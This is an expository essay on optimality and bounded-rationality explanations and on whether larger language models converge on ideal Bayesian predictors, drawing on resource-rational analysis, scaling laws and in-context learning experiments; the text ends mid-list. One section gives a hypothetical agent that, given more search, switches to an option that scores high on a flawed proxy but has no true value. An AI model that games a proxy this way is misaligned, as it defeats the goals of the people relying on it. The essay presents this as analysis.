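# Predicting how larger AI models behave by relaxing the resource limits in optimality explanations

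## Optimality explanations and resource limits

An optimality explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by identifying a problem the system solves and showing that the behaviour is the best solution, or close to it. Biologists use such explanations for bird flight, economists for the choices of buyers and firms, and psychologists for much of human perception and judgement. Machine-learning researchers now use them for trained AI models. Real systems rarely match the best solution exactly, so theorists usually add a resource constraint, a limit on what the system can compute or store, and argue that the system does as well as the limit allows.

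Explaining a system's behavior as optimal given its resource limits also yields a tentative prediction about larger AI models. If limits account for the gap between a system and an ideal reasoner, a system with looser limits should come closer to the ideal, and larger AI models have looser limits. How reliable this prediction is depends on the kind of optimality explanation it is based on, and the kinds differ more than one would expect from their shared vocabulary.

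### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson gave the method its modern form in 1990 and called it rational analysis. He assumed that human cognition fits its environment about as well as it could. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) lists his six steps. The theorist specifies the goals of the cognitive system, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour from these, checks it against the experimental literature and, if the predictions are wrong, repeats the process.

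Psychologists have asked people how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The goal is a good guess, and the environment is the real spread of baking times. A reasoner who knows that spread starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possible total before any evidence about this particular cake. The 45 minutes rule out every shorter total. The reasoner then uses Bayes' theorem to reweight the remaining totals by how well each accounts for the evidence, which gives the posterior. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes how the median human guess lies close to the median of the posterior for cakes, film running times, poem lengths and several other quantities.

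This explanation describes a problem and its ideal solution, not the steps by which anyone arrives at a guess. The neuroscientist David Marr called this the computational level of analysis and separated it from the algorithmic level, which concerns the procedure that approximates the solution. The separation makes the method powerful but also somewhat hard to test. An ideal solution helps explain a mind only to the extent that the mind solves the problem well, which the theorist has assumed. Griffiths and colleagues also note that Anderson's programme has no stopping criterion. A theorist who is free to revise the goals, the environment and the limits until the predictions fit will probably get a fit. They propose defining the ideal without limits and adding the limits afterwards, as a separate analysis. This order is better for forecasting because the ideal stays the same while the limits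 change.

### The best program a machine can run

Computer scientists faced the same problem when designing agents. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian criticized AI for basing its theory on perfect rationality, which no machine can achieve. They describe an agent by its agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest expected utility among all possible functions, whether or not any computer could produce the actions in time. Their example is tournament chess, where a program that searches to the end of the game will find the best move, but long after its clock has run out.

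Their remedy, bounded optimality, keeps the objective and changes the set over which one maximises. Write U for the score on the objective, E for the average over the environments the agent may face, and L(R) for the set of programs that run within resources R. Then the best attainable scores with and without the limit are:

V(R) = max E[U(l)], over every program l in L(R)

V(ideal) = max E[U(f)], over every agent function f

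The behaviour that attains V(R) is the constrained optimum, and the behaviour that attains V(ideal) is the unconstrained ideal. Some program always attains V(R). For example, a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected tournament result, though Russell and Subramanian say they cannot identify it.

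A larger machine can still run everything the smaller one could, so V(R) never falls as R grows. But the machine's behaviour can change abruptly, as one of their toy cases shows. A machine has three decision rules, with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. When it knows its deadline, the best program is the best single rule that finishes in time. That is the quick rule between two and five seconds, the middle one from five to seven, and the slow one after that. The reward rises in steps, and at each step the machine switches to a different rule, whose actions need not resemble those of the previous one. If the deadline instead falls at random in the first ten seconds, running only the slow rule, which has the highest expected reward, earns 0.21 on average, against 0.25 for running the quick rule and then the middle one.

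Resource limits can produce behavior opposite to the unbounded ideal, not just a rougher version of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When unbounded players repeat the game a fixed number of times, defection is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman showing that limited memory can change this. If each player is a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) and that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists.

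Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some fixed factor k such that l, on a machine k times faster or with k times the memory, does at least as well as any program on the original machine. (In the worst-case form, this must hold for every sufficiently complex environment; in the average-case form, for the expected score.) They describe such a program as "basically along the right lines". Because the comparison is with the best program on the *smaller* machine, a program can meet the definition and still be far from the unconstrained ideal. The definition therefore supports only the claim that the program can match a constrained optimum when given k times the speed or memory.

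### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, took bounded optimality back to psychology. They define a resource-rational mind as the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime among all the minds a given brain could implement. For a single decision they ask for the best heuristic h among those the brain can execute, where best means the largest value of

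E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

The cost of computation is mostly opportunity cost, since time and attention that a person uses on one problem are unavailable for others. The resource limit is therefore now a cost as well as a boundary, and one can relax it by reducing the cost of computation. Lieder and Griffiths attribute the maximisation to evolution, learning and cognitive development, so people don't have to do it in their heads. These processes leave people with simple rules that need little computation, such as taking the first option that is good enough.

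The procedure has five steps. The theorist states the problem and its ideal solution, posits a class of algorithms and their costs, finds the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost, tests its predictions on data, and then either stops or revises the assumptions about the problem or the architecture. Unlike Anderson's version, this one requires the theorist to write down the resource limits. Griffiths and colleagues observe that as computational costs become negligible, the analysis reduces to the pure computational-level account, which describes the unconstrained ideal.

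The forecast comes from relaxing a resource limit in the theorist's equation, and it applies to a real mind only if that mind re-optimises whenever its limits change. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a methodological device, say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and expect human heuristics to fall short of perfection. Their review also includes an unexpected departure from the optimum. In simple perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence before answering than they would under the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

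### A worked case: deciding from a few samples

In the clearest human example, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven new ones. People's pooled answers in such tasks match those of an ideal Bayesian learner that weighs every possible sorting rule by its posterior probability, but individuals' answers do not. Each person seems to have picked one or a few rules, with probability proportional to the posterior, and used them for all seven objects. Vul and colleagues therefore suppose that people act on a few samples from the posterior.

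Suppose there are two options and the posterior gives one of them a probability of 0.7 of being correct. The ideal reasoner always picks that option and is right 70% of the time. The sampler draws n samples from the posterior and picks the option that most of them favour. Let q be the chance that it picks the more probable option. With one sample, q is 0.7. With three, q is 0.784, the chance that at least two of them favour that option. The sampler's chance of being right is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), where the second term covers the cases in which it picks the less probable option and that option is correct.

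| Samples | Chance of choosing as the ideal does | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61% |
| 11 | about 92% | 67% |
| no limit | 100% | 70% |

The right-hand column shows convergence in value, where the average score approaches the ideal's score. The middle column shows convergence in behaviour, where the choices themselves approach the ideal's choices. It matters which of these a forecast is about. Both are complete in this example, but the score gets near its ceiling sooner. If the posterior probability were 0.51 instead of 0.7, a one-sample reasoner would depart from the ideal in 49% of decisions but lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of ideal behaviour when mistakes barely lower the score.

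Vul and colleagues then account for the time that sampling takes. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct choice pays a dollar. Guessing at random earns about $50. If a sample also takes a second, drawing one per decision leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more than guessing. As samples take less time, the best number per decision rises. It is still one if an error loses as much as a correct choice earns and fewer than ten samples fit into the time of one action. When samples take no time, the best policy is to draw infinitely many, which makes the sampler's choices ideal. Some evidence suggests that people adjust in this direction. Across 25 published experiments in which participants predicted which of several outcomes would pay off, the stakes correlated at 0.61 with the number of samples implied by participants'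 choices (both on a logarithmic scale). The experiments came from different laboratories and the number of samples was inferred from choices, so there is no direct observation that people drew more samples when the stakes were higher.

Michael Mozer and two colleagues objected that a person who uses two samples is doing something qualitatively different from Bayesian inference. Vul and colleagues answer that taking so few samples can be the best use of limited time. The objection still matters for forecasting, because two people can give identical answers under time pressure but respond differently to more time. Someone who holds a whole posterior but only had time to sample it once will move towards the ideal when given an hour, while someone who applies the one rule they know will give the same answer as before. Vul and colleagues also assume that the samples are perfect. Griffiths and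 colleagues note that producing even one such sample can be very hard, and if the samples come from the wrong distribution, drawing more of them only makes the person follow the wrong majority more consistently.

### Why researchers explain language models this way

The forecast applies the pattern in that table to AI, with model size, prompt length or computation in place of samples. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the weights, or parameters) to reduce error on some task. Most current language models use a network design called the transformer, which computes at each position in a text which other positions matter and combines information from them. Developers first train such a model on next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part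 of a word) given the text so far. They then usually train it further to give helpful or correct answers, which changes the objective.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computational-level explanation suits these models well. A model's billions of weights are hard to interpret, but people wrote down its training objective, so researchers can look it up, whereas psychologists have to guess what problem the human mind evolved to solve. Researchers still can't look up which features of the training text the model came to rely on.

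Their main example is that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Similarly, it decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. How common an answer is in text has no bearing on whether it is correct, but it does affect next-token prediction. Since 30 appears in text more often than 29, a theorist who starts from the training objective can predict the pattern in advance. These scores are old and tell us little about current models, but they illustrate how much an explanation depends on which problem we assume the model is solving. If the problem is counting, GPT-4's error looks strange. In Bayesian terms, GPT-4 was relying on a prior over likely text where a better counter would have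 had decisive evidence. If this interpretation is right, the error should fade as models get better at extracting that evidence, but the interpretation could be wrong.

The same framework covers in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. For example, a model given a few words paired with their French translations, then a new word, supplies the French. An ideal reasoner would treat the examples as evidence about which task it faces, form a posterior over the possible tasks, and average their predictions, weighted by that posterior. This Bayes-optimal predictor is optimal only relative to a prior, which might cover just the tasks in the training data or the whole family they came from. Ku and colleagues recommend Bayesian ideals as benchmarks even for models that approximate them only roughly, because a model's departures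 from the ideal are clues to the algorithm it runs. This use is more modest than forecasting, since it doesn't require models to eventually reach the ideal.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) go further in *Are More Tokens Rational?* and credit language models themselves with resource rationality. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a puzzle with 3 to 16 variables, two of which determine an outcome. The model must find the pair from a list of trials, either by testing pairs one at a time or by going through the trials and eliminating the pairs that each one excludes. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. With many, they shifted towards elimination, but less so, or hardly at all, for logical functions where a single trial excludes little. Because the models were not explicitly rewarded for saving computation, Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning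 alone. The shift is in the direction a resource-rational analysis would predict. But the study did not work out what resources each strategy uses and derive the best choice, as an optimality explanation must do to show more than that a system adapts. Its best statistical model also accounts for only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16).

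## The forecast and its premises

The forecast that larger AI models will behave more like an ideal reasoner is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. Today's model is near the constrained optimum for some objective O.
2. The limit that developers are about to relax is what keeps the model from the unconstrained ideal.
3. Theorists know the ideal for O, and it is specific enough to predict behaviour.
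4. Developers will train the larger system on the same O and on similar data.

GPT-4's trouble with counting letters illustrates the role of each premise. The objective O is next-token prediction, and GPT-4 supposedly predicted text about as well as a network of its size could. It favored 30 over 29 because 30 is a common number and it had too little capacity to count reliably, so capacity is the limit to relax. An ideal predictor would count. GPT-4's successors learn from the same kind of text with the same objective. If all these claims are true, the preference for 30 should fade as models grow. If one is false, the preference might still fade, but the argument would not explain why.

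### Whether training finds the best program

The claim that today's model is near its constrained optimum is probably the easiest to doubt. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. It does not search all the programs that fit within the limits, so it is not guaranteed to find the best weights the network could hold.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, give a general reason for caution. Suppose an agent tries to allow for its own limits by choosing the policy with the highest utility after subtracting a penalty for the resources used to evaluate it. This is another exact maximisation, typically harder than the original, and it uses resources that the agent has not counted. Adding another level of reasoning to count them only repeats the problem. With an AI model, the developer does the searching, but the developer's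 resources are also limited.

It helps to separate the shortfall that comes from the limit and the shortfall that comes from training. Let S(R) be the score of the model that training actually produces with resources R. Then

V(ideal) − S(R) = [V(ideal) − V(R)] + [V(R) − S(R)]

The first bracket is the shortfall due to the limit, and the second is the shortfall due to imperfect training. Relaxing the limit never increases the first, but it could move the second in either direction. Suppose that in a larger model the shortfall due to the limit falls from 0.10 to 0.04, while the shortfall due to imperfect training rises from 0.02 to 0.09 because the larger network is harder to train. The total shortfall then rises from 0.12 to 0.13, so the larger model is worse even though the best program it could run is better.

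A defender of the forecast can reply that training can be imperfect as long as models fall only slightly short of optimal and the shortfall stays small as they grow. Some evidence for this comes from simple tasks such as linear regression, where researchers can compute the optimal behaviour. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares transformers with two Bayes-optimal predictors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. These two predictors explain most of what the models do, except in an intermediate range of training conditions. Cruder predictors, such as one that always answers with the mean, stop matching the models' behaviour very early in training.

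That is good evidence that training can bring a model near *an* ideal. It doesn't show that the models are at their constrained optimum, which would require showing that no better program fits in the same network. A network of realistic size has far too many alternative programs to check.

### Whether the right limit is being relaxed

Ortega and Braun's theory represents an agent's resources with a single number. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that many factors can limit deliberation, but say their central assumption is that all of them condense into that number. If they do, relaxing any limit moves the agent towards the ideal. But AI models are limited in several resources, and more of one is a poor substitute for another, so relaxing the wrong limit may achieve little.

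Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a formula in which it achieves almost nothing. Write N for a model's number of parameters, D for the number of tokens in its training data, H for the loss of an ideal predictor, and A, B, α and β for positive constants. Then, ignoring small terms,

loss = max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H

The loss depends only on the larger of the two fractions. Suppose the capacity term A/N^α is 0.2 and the data term B/D^β is 0.3. Majumdar cites an estimate of about 0.348 for α, which means that doubling the number of parameters cuts the capacity term by about a fifth, to 0.16. The loss does not change, because the data term is still 0.3.

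Majumdar's derivation relies on strong assumptions about the statistics of text and how many parameters each pattern requires, so this strict bottleneck is conjectural. The better-known Chinchilla law, which researchers fitted to the losses of real language models, adds the two terms. Under that law, the same doubling lowers the excess loss from 0.50 to 0.46. Under either formula, even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would still have an excess loss of 0.3.

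A model may also lack information. The term H measures the uncertainty about the output that remains when an ideal predictor is given the input. An answer may depend on a document that isn't in the prompt, or a diagnosis on a test that no one has run, and a larger model can't make up for either. Adding the document to the prompt lowers H, so the ideal predictor improves along with the model. Unlike relaxing a capacity limit, relaxing a context limit therefore changes the optimum the model is compared with. Anyone who forecasts convergence from longer prompts has to specify whether the ideal predictor is given the short prompt or the long one.

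Researchers can find which limit matters by varying one resource at a time, which is practical for small models but expensive for large ones. Which limit matters can also change with scale. In the example above, capacity becomes the main limit once the developer adds enough data to bring the data term below 0.2.

### Whether the ideal is specific enough

Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. A theorist who picks O after seeing the behaviour will therefore fit it perfectly without forecasting anything.

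Suppose an agent is trying to maximise U, runs out of time without warning, and commits to the best policy it has found so far. As Ortega and colleagues describe it, the agent appears to an outside observer to be deliberately maximising U minus a cost. An observer who treats that cost as part of what the agent wants will wrongly expect it to act the same way when it has more time.

Language models are a better case than most because researchers can look up the training objective. It is usually log loss, which penalises a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The ideal for log loss is unique on every input that can occur. It is the true probability of each next token given the text so far. Majumdar uses a standard identity:

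expected loss = H + average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Here the excess risk equals the KL divergence between the ideal's behaviour and the model's, so as the model's risk approaches the ideal's, its behaviour does too. For example, Pinsker's inequality implies that if the excess risk is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the model's probability for any set of next tokens differs from the true one by at most 0.1 on average.

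This reply is strong, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The loss is an average over text like the training data, so a model can be far from the ideal on unusual prompts without raising it much. The ideal text predictor also differs from an ideal counter because it has to predict people's mistakes. If one in twenty people who write down a letter count get it wrong, a perfect predictor of their writing gives 5% of its probability to wrong counts. And on a task the model never saw in training, the memorising and generalising predictors can give different answers even though each is Bayes-optimal for its own prior, so a theorist can't predict the model's behaviour from optimality alone.

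### Whether the objective stays the same

Developers rarely just enlarge a model. After next-token prediction, they usually train it further on a different objective, which can change what the best behaviour is. For example, a model rewarded only for correct counts should stop reproducing the miscounts that an ideal text predictor would copy.

Further training on one task can also make a model worse at others. In Majumdar's analysis, the training reallocates a fixed capacity towards the new task, and the damage to another task scales with √(1 − ρ²). Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two tasks are in the way the tokens of an output depend on each other. At a similarity of 0.9, the damage is still 44% of what it would be at a similarity of 0. If the analysis is right, a large model could improve on its new objective while moving away from the ideal text predictor on almost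 every other task.

One can restrict the forecast to models trained only on next-token prediction, which keeps the objective fixed but leaves out most of the systems people use. The alternative is to derive a new ideal for the objective used in later training. This is hard when the scores come from human raters or another model, since nobody has a formula for which outputs would score highest.

### What extra resources guarantee

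As long as extra resources only add to the programs a system could run, the best achievable score V(R) never falls as R grows. It also can't exceed V(ideal), so it levels off at or below that value. It approaches V(ideal) only if programs that run within finite resources can score arbitrarily close to V(ideal).

Such a sequence does not always exist. For example, a set of texts could each have 1,000 tokens, with the first token "heads" or "tails" at random and the last token repeating it. The ideal predictor always gets the last token right. A model that reads only the latest 100 tokens gets it right half the time, however many parameters it has, because none of the programs that extra parameters add has access to the first token. A context long enough to include the first token solves the problem.

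Theorems about real learning methods tend to have conditions of this sort. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proves that a model's predictions from examples in its prompt become optimal as the number of examples grows without limit, if the prompt's task is distinct enough from the other tasks the model could infer. Without that condition, it proves only that the expected error falls as each example gets longer. When a forecast relaxes two limits together, the result may also depend on which grows faster.

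The assumption that resources only add programs can also fail. If a developer makes a model reason at length before every answer, the model can no longer answer quickly, and the best achievable score could go down.

### Near-ideal scores with different choices

The guarantee about V(R) covers scores but not behaviour. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) proposed a rule for limited agents that makes it easy to calculate how far scores and behaviour can diverge.

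In Ortega and Braun's theory, an agent starts with a default p0(a), the probability that it would take each action a without deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(a), which uses resources. Ortega and Braun assume that the resources needed to narrow the possibilities down to an event depend only on the event's probability, add up over successive steps, and are greater for less probable events. The only formula for these resources that fits the assumptions is −(1/β) times the logarithm of the probability, where β sets the exchange rate between information and utility. They compare this to compressing a gas into part of a box, which takes more work the smaller the part is.

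An agent that weighs expected utility against this cost maximises

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log[p(a)/p0(a)]

and the probabilities that do so are

p(a) proportional to p0(a) exp(βU(a))

A high β means that deliberation carries a small penalty. With infinite β, the agent always takes the best action, and with β = 0 it follows its default. This approach is called information-theoretic bounded rationality. It penalizes information processing, whereas bounded optimality limits the set of programs.

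Suppose an agent with β = 10 chooses between two actions with utilities 1 and 0.9, and its default is to choose each with equal probability. It is e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7, times as likely to take the better action as the worse one, so it takes the worse one 27% of the time. It loses 0.1 each time, for an average loss of only 0.027. After subtracting the information penalty, its average utility is 0.962, the highest any policy can achieve. Tossing a coin would give 0.95, and always taking the better action would give 0.931.

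| β | Difference in utility | Chance of taking the worse action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 27% | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 47.5% | 0.00005 |

In the first three rows, score and behaviour both approach the ideal. In the last row, the penalty on deliberation is a hundred times smaller than in the main example and the loss is tiny, yet the agent chooses almost at random. With two actions and an even default, the average loss never exceeds about 0.28/β, whatever the utilities are. No similar bound holds for behaviour, because the chance of taking the worse action approaches zero only when the difference in utility is large compared with 1/β.

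Exact ties are worse for the forecaster, because the default's influence on the choice never fades. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which restates the rule, notes that the default breaks ties even as β goes to infinity. (Ortega and colleagues instead give an even split between tied actions in that limit, which follows from the rule only if the default gives them equal probability.) If two actions are equally good and the default favours one by 90% to 10%, the agent chooses between them in that proportion at every β. An agent with the opposite default would earn the same ideal score but usually do something different. The restatement also requires the default probability p0(a) to be above zero for every action. If the best action has a default probability of zero, the agent never takes it, however large β becomes.

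With more options, the difference can be very large. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among a million policies, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, in random order. The agent draws policies at random until it accepts one, and the probability of accepting a policy rises with its utility. Their formulas imply that at β = 10 the agent inspects about 19 policies on average and gets a utility of about 0.89. At β = 100 it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99, which is within 1% of the maximum, but the chance that it has chosen the best policy is only about 1 in 5,000. Because the utilities were in random order, a policy with nearly the highest utility need not resemble the best one in any other way.

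The ideal is therefore least useful for predicting choices that barely affect the score on O. For a language model, these might include its tone, which of several correct answers it gives, and how it responds to rare prompts. People may still care a great deal about some of these choices.

### When relaxing a limit does harm

Loosening a resource limit can also make an agent's choices worse by the standard people care about. Suppose an agent picks whichever option scores highest on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for true value. With little search, it considers only option A, which has a true value of 10 and a proxy value of 10. With more search, it also finds option B, which has a true value of 0 and a proxy value of 12, so it switches to B and the true value of its choice falls to 0. The proxy was already flawed, but the flaw had no effect until the agent searched enough to find B.

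Economists have a general version of this problem. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting one more of the others may reduce welfare. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, explains the idea with a cook who sets out to make a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. The cook should buy a cake or make something else rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

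In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) analyzes an economy with three equally important goods. Welfare is highest when none of them is taxed. But if one good has a 10% tax that nobody can remove, the best tax on a second good is 4.6%, and abolishing a tax of up to 9.6% on that second good lowers welfare. If the fixed tax is 100%, abolishing a second tax of up to 61% lowers welfare. The fixed tax pushes buyers away from the first good, and a tax on the second offsets part of that distortion.

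*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics of the theory of second best from its economic interpretation and shows how to extend the theory to other domains. In the hypothetical search example, an accurate proxy and unlimited search would together give the best outcome, but more search alone makes the outcome worse. The example is an analogy and doesn't apply Lipsey and Lancaster's proof.

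The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who don't know how the distortions interact should follow the ideal rule. He assumed that welfare falls faster and faster as a policy moves away from its best setting. If the best setting is equally likely to lie on either side of the ideal rule, a step away from the rule in either direction then reduces welfare on average. Lipsey replied that this reasoning favours keeping the current policy, whatever it is, since real economies don't start at the ideal rule. He also denied that welfare generally falls this way, because that would imply that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. I think Lipsey's argument is stronger.

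By the same reasoning, if an AI model still has another defect, we cannot assume that relaxing a limit will help or hurt unless we know something about that defect.

Knowing a bound on the proxy's error is sometimes enough. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, an agent that maximises it loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best option it has considered, so more search is fairly safe when ε is small. In the example, the proxy is wrong about B by 12, so the bound allows a large loss.

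The example also shows how small-scale evidence can mislead. While the agent finds only A, its behaviour is equally consistent with maximising true value and with maximising the proxy. A theorist who took O to be true value would wrongly forecast that more search will do no harm, while one who took O to be the proxy would correctly forecast the switch to B.

### Making the forecast testable

To make the forecast testable, researchers specify the ideal, the limit and the measure of distance before anyone trains the larger model. For example, the ideal might be the generalising predictor for a stated family of tasks, and the limit might be parameter count, with training data, prompt length and inference compute held fixed. The distance could be the average KL divergence between the ideal's outputs and the model's on a stated set of prompts. Researchers then measure that distance in small models,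 fit a curve, and publish the distance they predict for a larger model before measuring it.

Suppose models with 1, 2 and 4 million parameters are at distances of 0.100, 0.079 and 0.062 from the ideal. Each doubling multiplies the distance by about 0.79. If that continues, the distance will be 0.030 at 32 million parameters and 0.009 at about a billion. But a curve that levels off at 0.02 fits the three small models almost equally well, and it predicts 0.037 and 0.024 at those sizes. Only the first curve implies that the distance shrinks to zero as models grow. A serious test therefore needs a large jump in scale, and whoever runs it should state the rival prediction as well as the favoured one.

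Scaling laws are the closest current practice to this kind of forecast, since researchers fit them to smaller models and use them to plan larger ones. But for ordinary text, nobody knows the ideal predictor's loss. Researchers estimate it from the same curve, as the level at which the loss seems to flatten out, so they can't use the curve as independent evidence that the models are approaching the ideal. Majumdar likewise says that his ceilings on reliability are not directly observable and that estimating them from finite samples is an open problem. Artificial tasks avoid this difficulty because researchers can compute the ideal exactly, though results on them may not carry over to ordinary text.

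The choice of prompts matters as much as the curve. If the memorising and generalising predictors give the same answer to a prompt, a model's answer can't show which of them it is approaching. A test for proxy-seeking has the same problem if it contains only options like A. Prompts are most useful when the candidate ideals give different answers to them, and researchers should choose these prompts before seeing the larger model's answers.

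## More capacity and the choice of ideal

As a model grows, it could approach either the memorising predictor or the generalising one. In several experiments, extra capacity moved small transformers towards the memorising predictor, which does worse on new tasks.

### Two priors for one urn

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, where each ball is put back after it is drawn. The training data come in equal amounts from only two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%. These urns belong to a much wider collection in which every red fraction between 0 and 1 is equally common.

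The memorising predictor starts with a probability of one half on each training urn. Every red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% urn by four, and every other ball divides them by four. After 6 reds in 10 draws, the odds are 4^(6 − 4), or 16 to 1, so the probability of red on the next draw is

(16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 0.765

The generalising predictor starts with a uniform distribution over the fraction of reds. After r reds in n draws, its probability that the next draw is red is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 7/12, or 0.583.

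Now suppose the balls come from a new urn in which 60% are red. The table gives each predictor's probability of red and how much its expected log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the urn's contents.

| Evidence | Memorising: probability of red | Memorising: extra loss | Generalising: probability of red | Generalising: extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 reds in 10 | 0.765 | 0.067 | 0.583 | 0.0006 |
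| 60 reds in 100 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.598 | 0.00001 |

When the balls come from a 60% urn, more draws make the memorising predictor worse, because it can't represent that urn and instead concentrates its probability on the 80% urn. But if the balls come from the 80% urn, the memorising predictor is better than the generalising one. After 8 reds in 10 draws, it gives red a probability of 0.800, while the generalising predictor gives 0.75.

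The disagreement shrinks as the training data cover more urns. With nine training urns, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% red, the memorising predictor also gives 0.583 after 6 reds in 10 draws. The predictors would still differ on a new urn that is 65% red, but only after enough draws to rule out all but the nearest training urns. The memorising predictor's error would then be at most about 0.05. Which ideal a model approaches therefore matters most when the training tasks are a sparse sample of the family they come from.

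### Where more capacity helps

The two ideals coincide when the developer generates a new task for every training sequence, because the training tasks then cover the whole family. A sufficiently large network then seems to get close to Bayesian inference. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of ten inputs. Half of the functions had a first coefficient of 3, the other half had −3, and the remaining coefficients were random. At every prompt length, the transformer's errors and the coefficients recovered from its answers almost exactly matched those of the Bayes-optimal predictor. The match in coefficients is evidence of convergence in behaviour as well as in value.

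Panwar and colleagues cite earlier findings that transformers with one or a few layers give the same answers as gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps, and that transformers with more capacity come closer to the Bayesian answer. They hypothesize that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can achieve. If so, the small network is at its constrained optimum, and adding layers relaxes the limit that matters.

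Even in this favourable case, the ideal takes its biases from the training data. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of waves and gave them prompts with too few examples to determine the function. The transformers' guesses favoured no frequency when all were equally common in training, low frequencies when those were more common, and high frequencies when those were more common. A forecaster who expected larger transformers to prefer simple functions would be right about one of these training mixtures and wrong about the others.

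### A threshold in the number of tasks

The two ideals differ when the same tasks recur throughout training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output equal to the sum of the inputs weighted by the coefficients, plus noise. The transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. Training used only a fixed set of tasks, whose coefficients were drawn from a normal distribution.

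The memorising predictor for this problem is a weighted average of the training tasks, with more weight on those that fit the examples better. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits coefficients to the examples while keeping the coefficients small.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, and its error approached that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then kept the list of tasks fixed and trained on more sequences from each. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The extra training moved the transformer's outputs towards the memorising predictor below this threshold and towards ridge regression above it.

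They called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the transformer did not reach the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, which the memorising predictor achieves. The transformer did well on new tasks partly because it fell short of the optimum for its training objective.

More layers or wider internal representations raised the threshold, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered it. The main transformer had eight layers. For a transformer with four layers and half the width, Raventós and colleagues estimated a threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks from how its outputs changed during training. Training on 8,192 tasks would therefore put the smaller transformer above its threshold and the larger one below. Between the two thresholds, additional data move the larger model towards memorising and the smaller one towards generalising, the opposite of what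 one would expect if capacity simply made models better at new tasks.

The length of training matters too. Panwar and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and tracked the error on new tasks during training. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, that error fell until it matched ridge regression, then rose again as the transformer began to memorise the training tasks. Researchers call this transient generalisation. A model tested only midway through such a run would appear to be converging on the generalising ideal.

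### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* gives a single quantitative account of both effects, the shift towards generalising with more tasks and the drift back towards memorising with more training. The researchers trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks in three settings:

- **Urns.** The model predicts the next ball from an urn that holds 8, 12 or 16 kinds.
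- **Linear regression.** The model predicts outputs from examples, much as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues.
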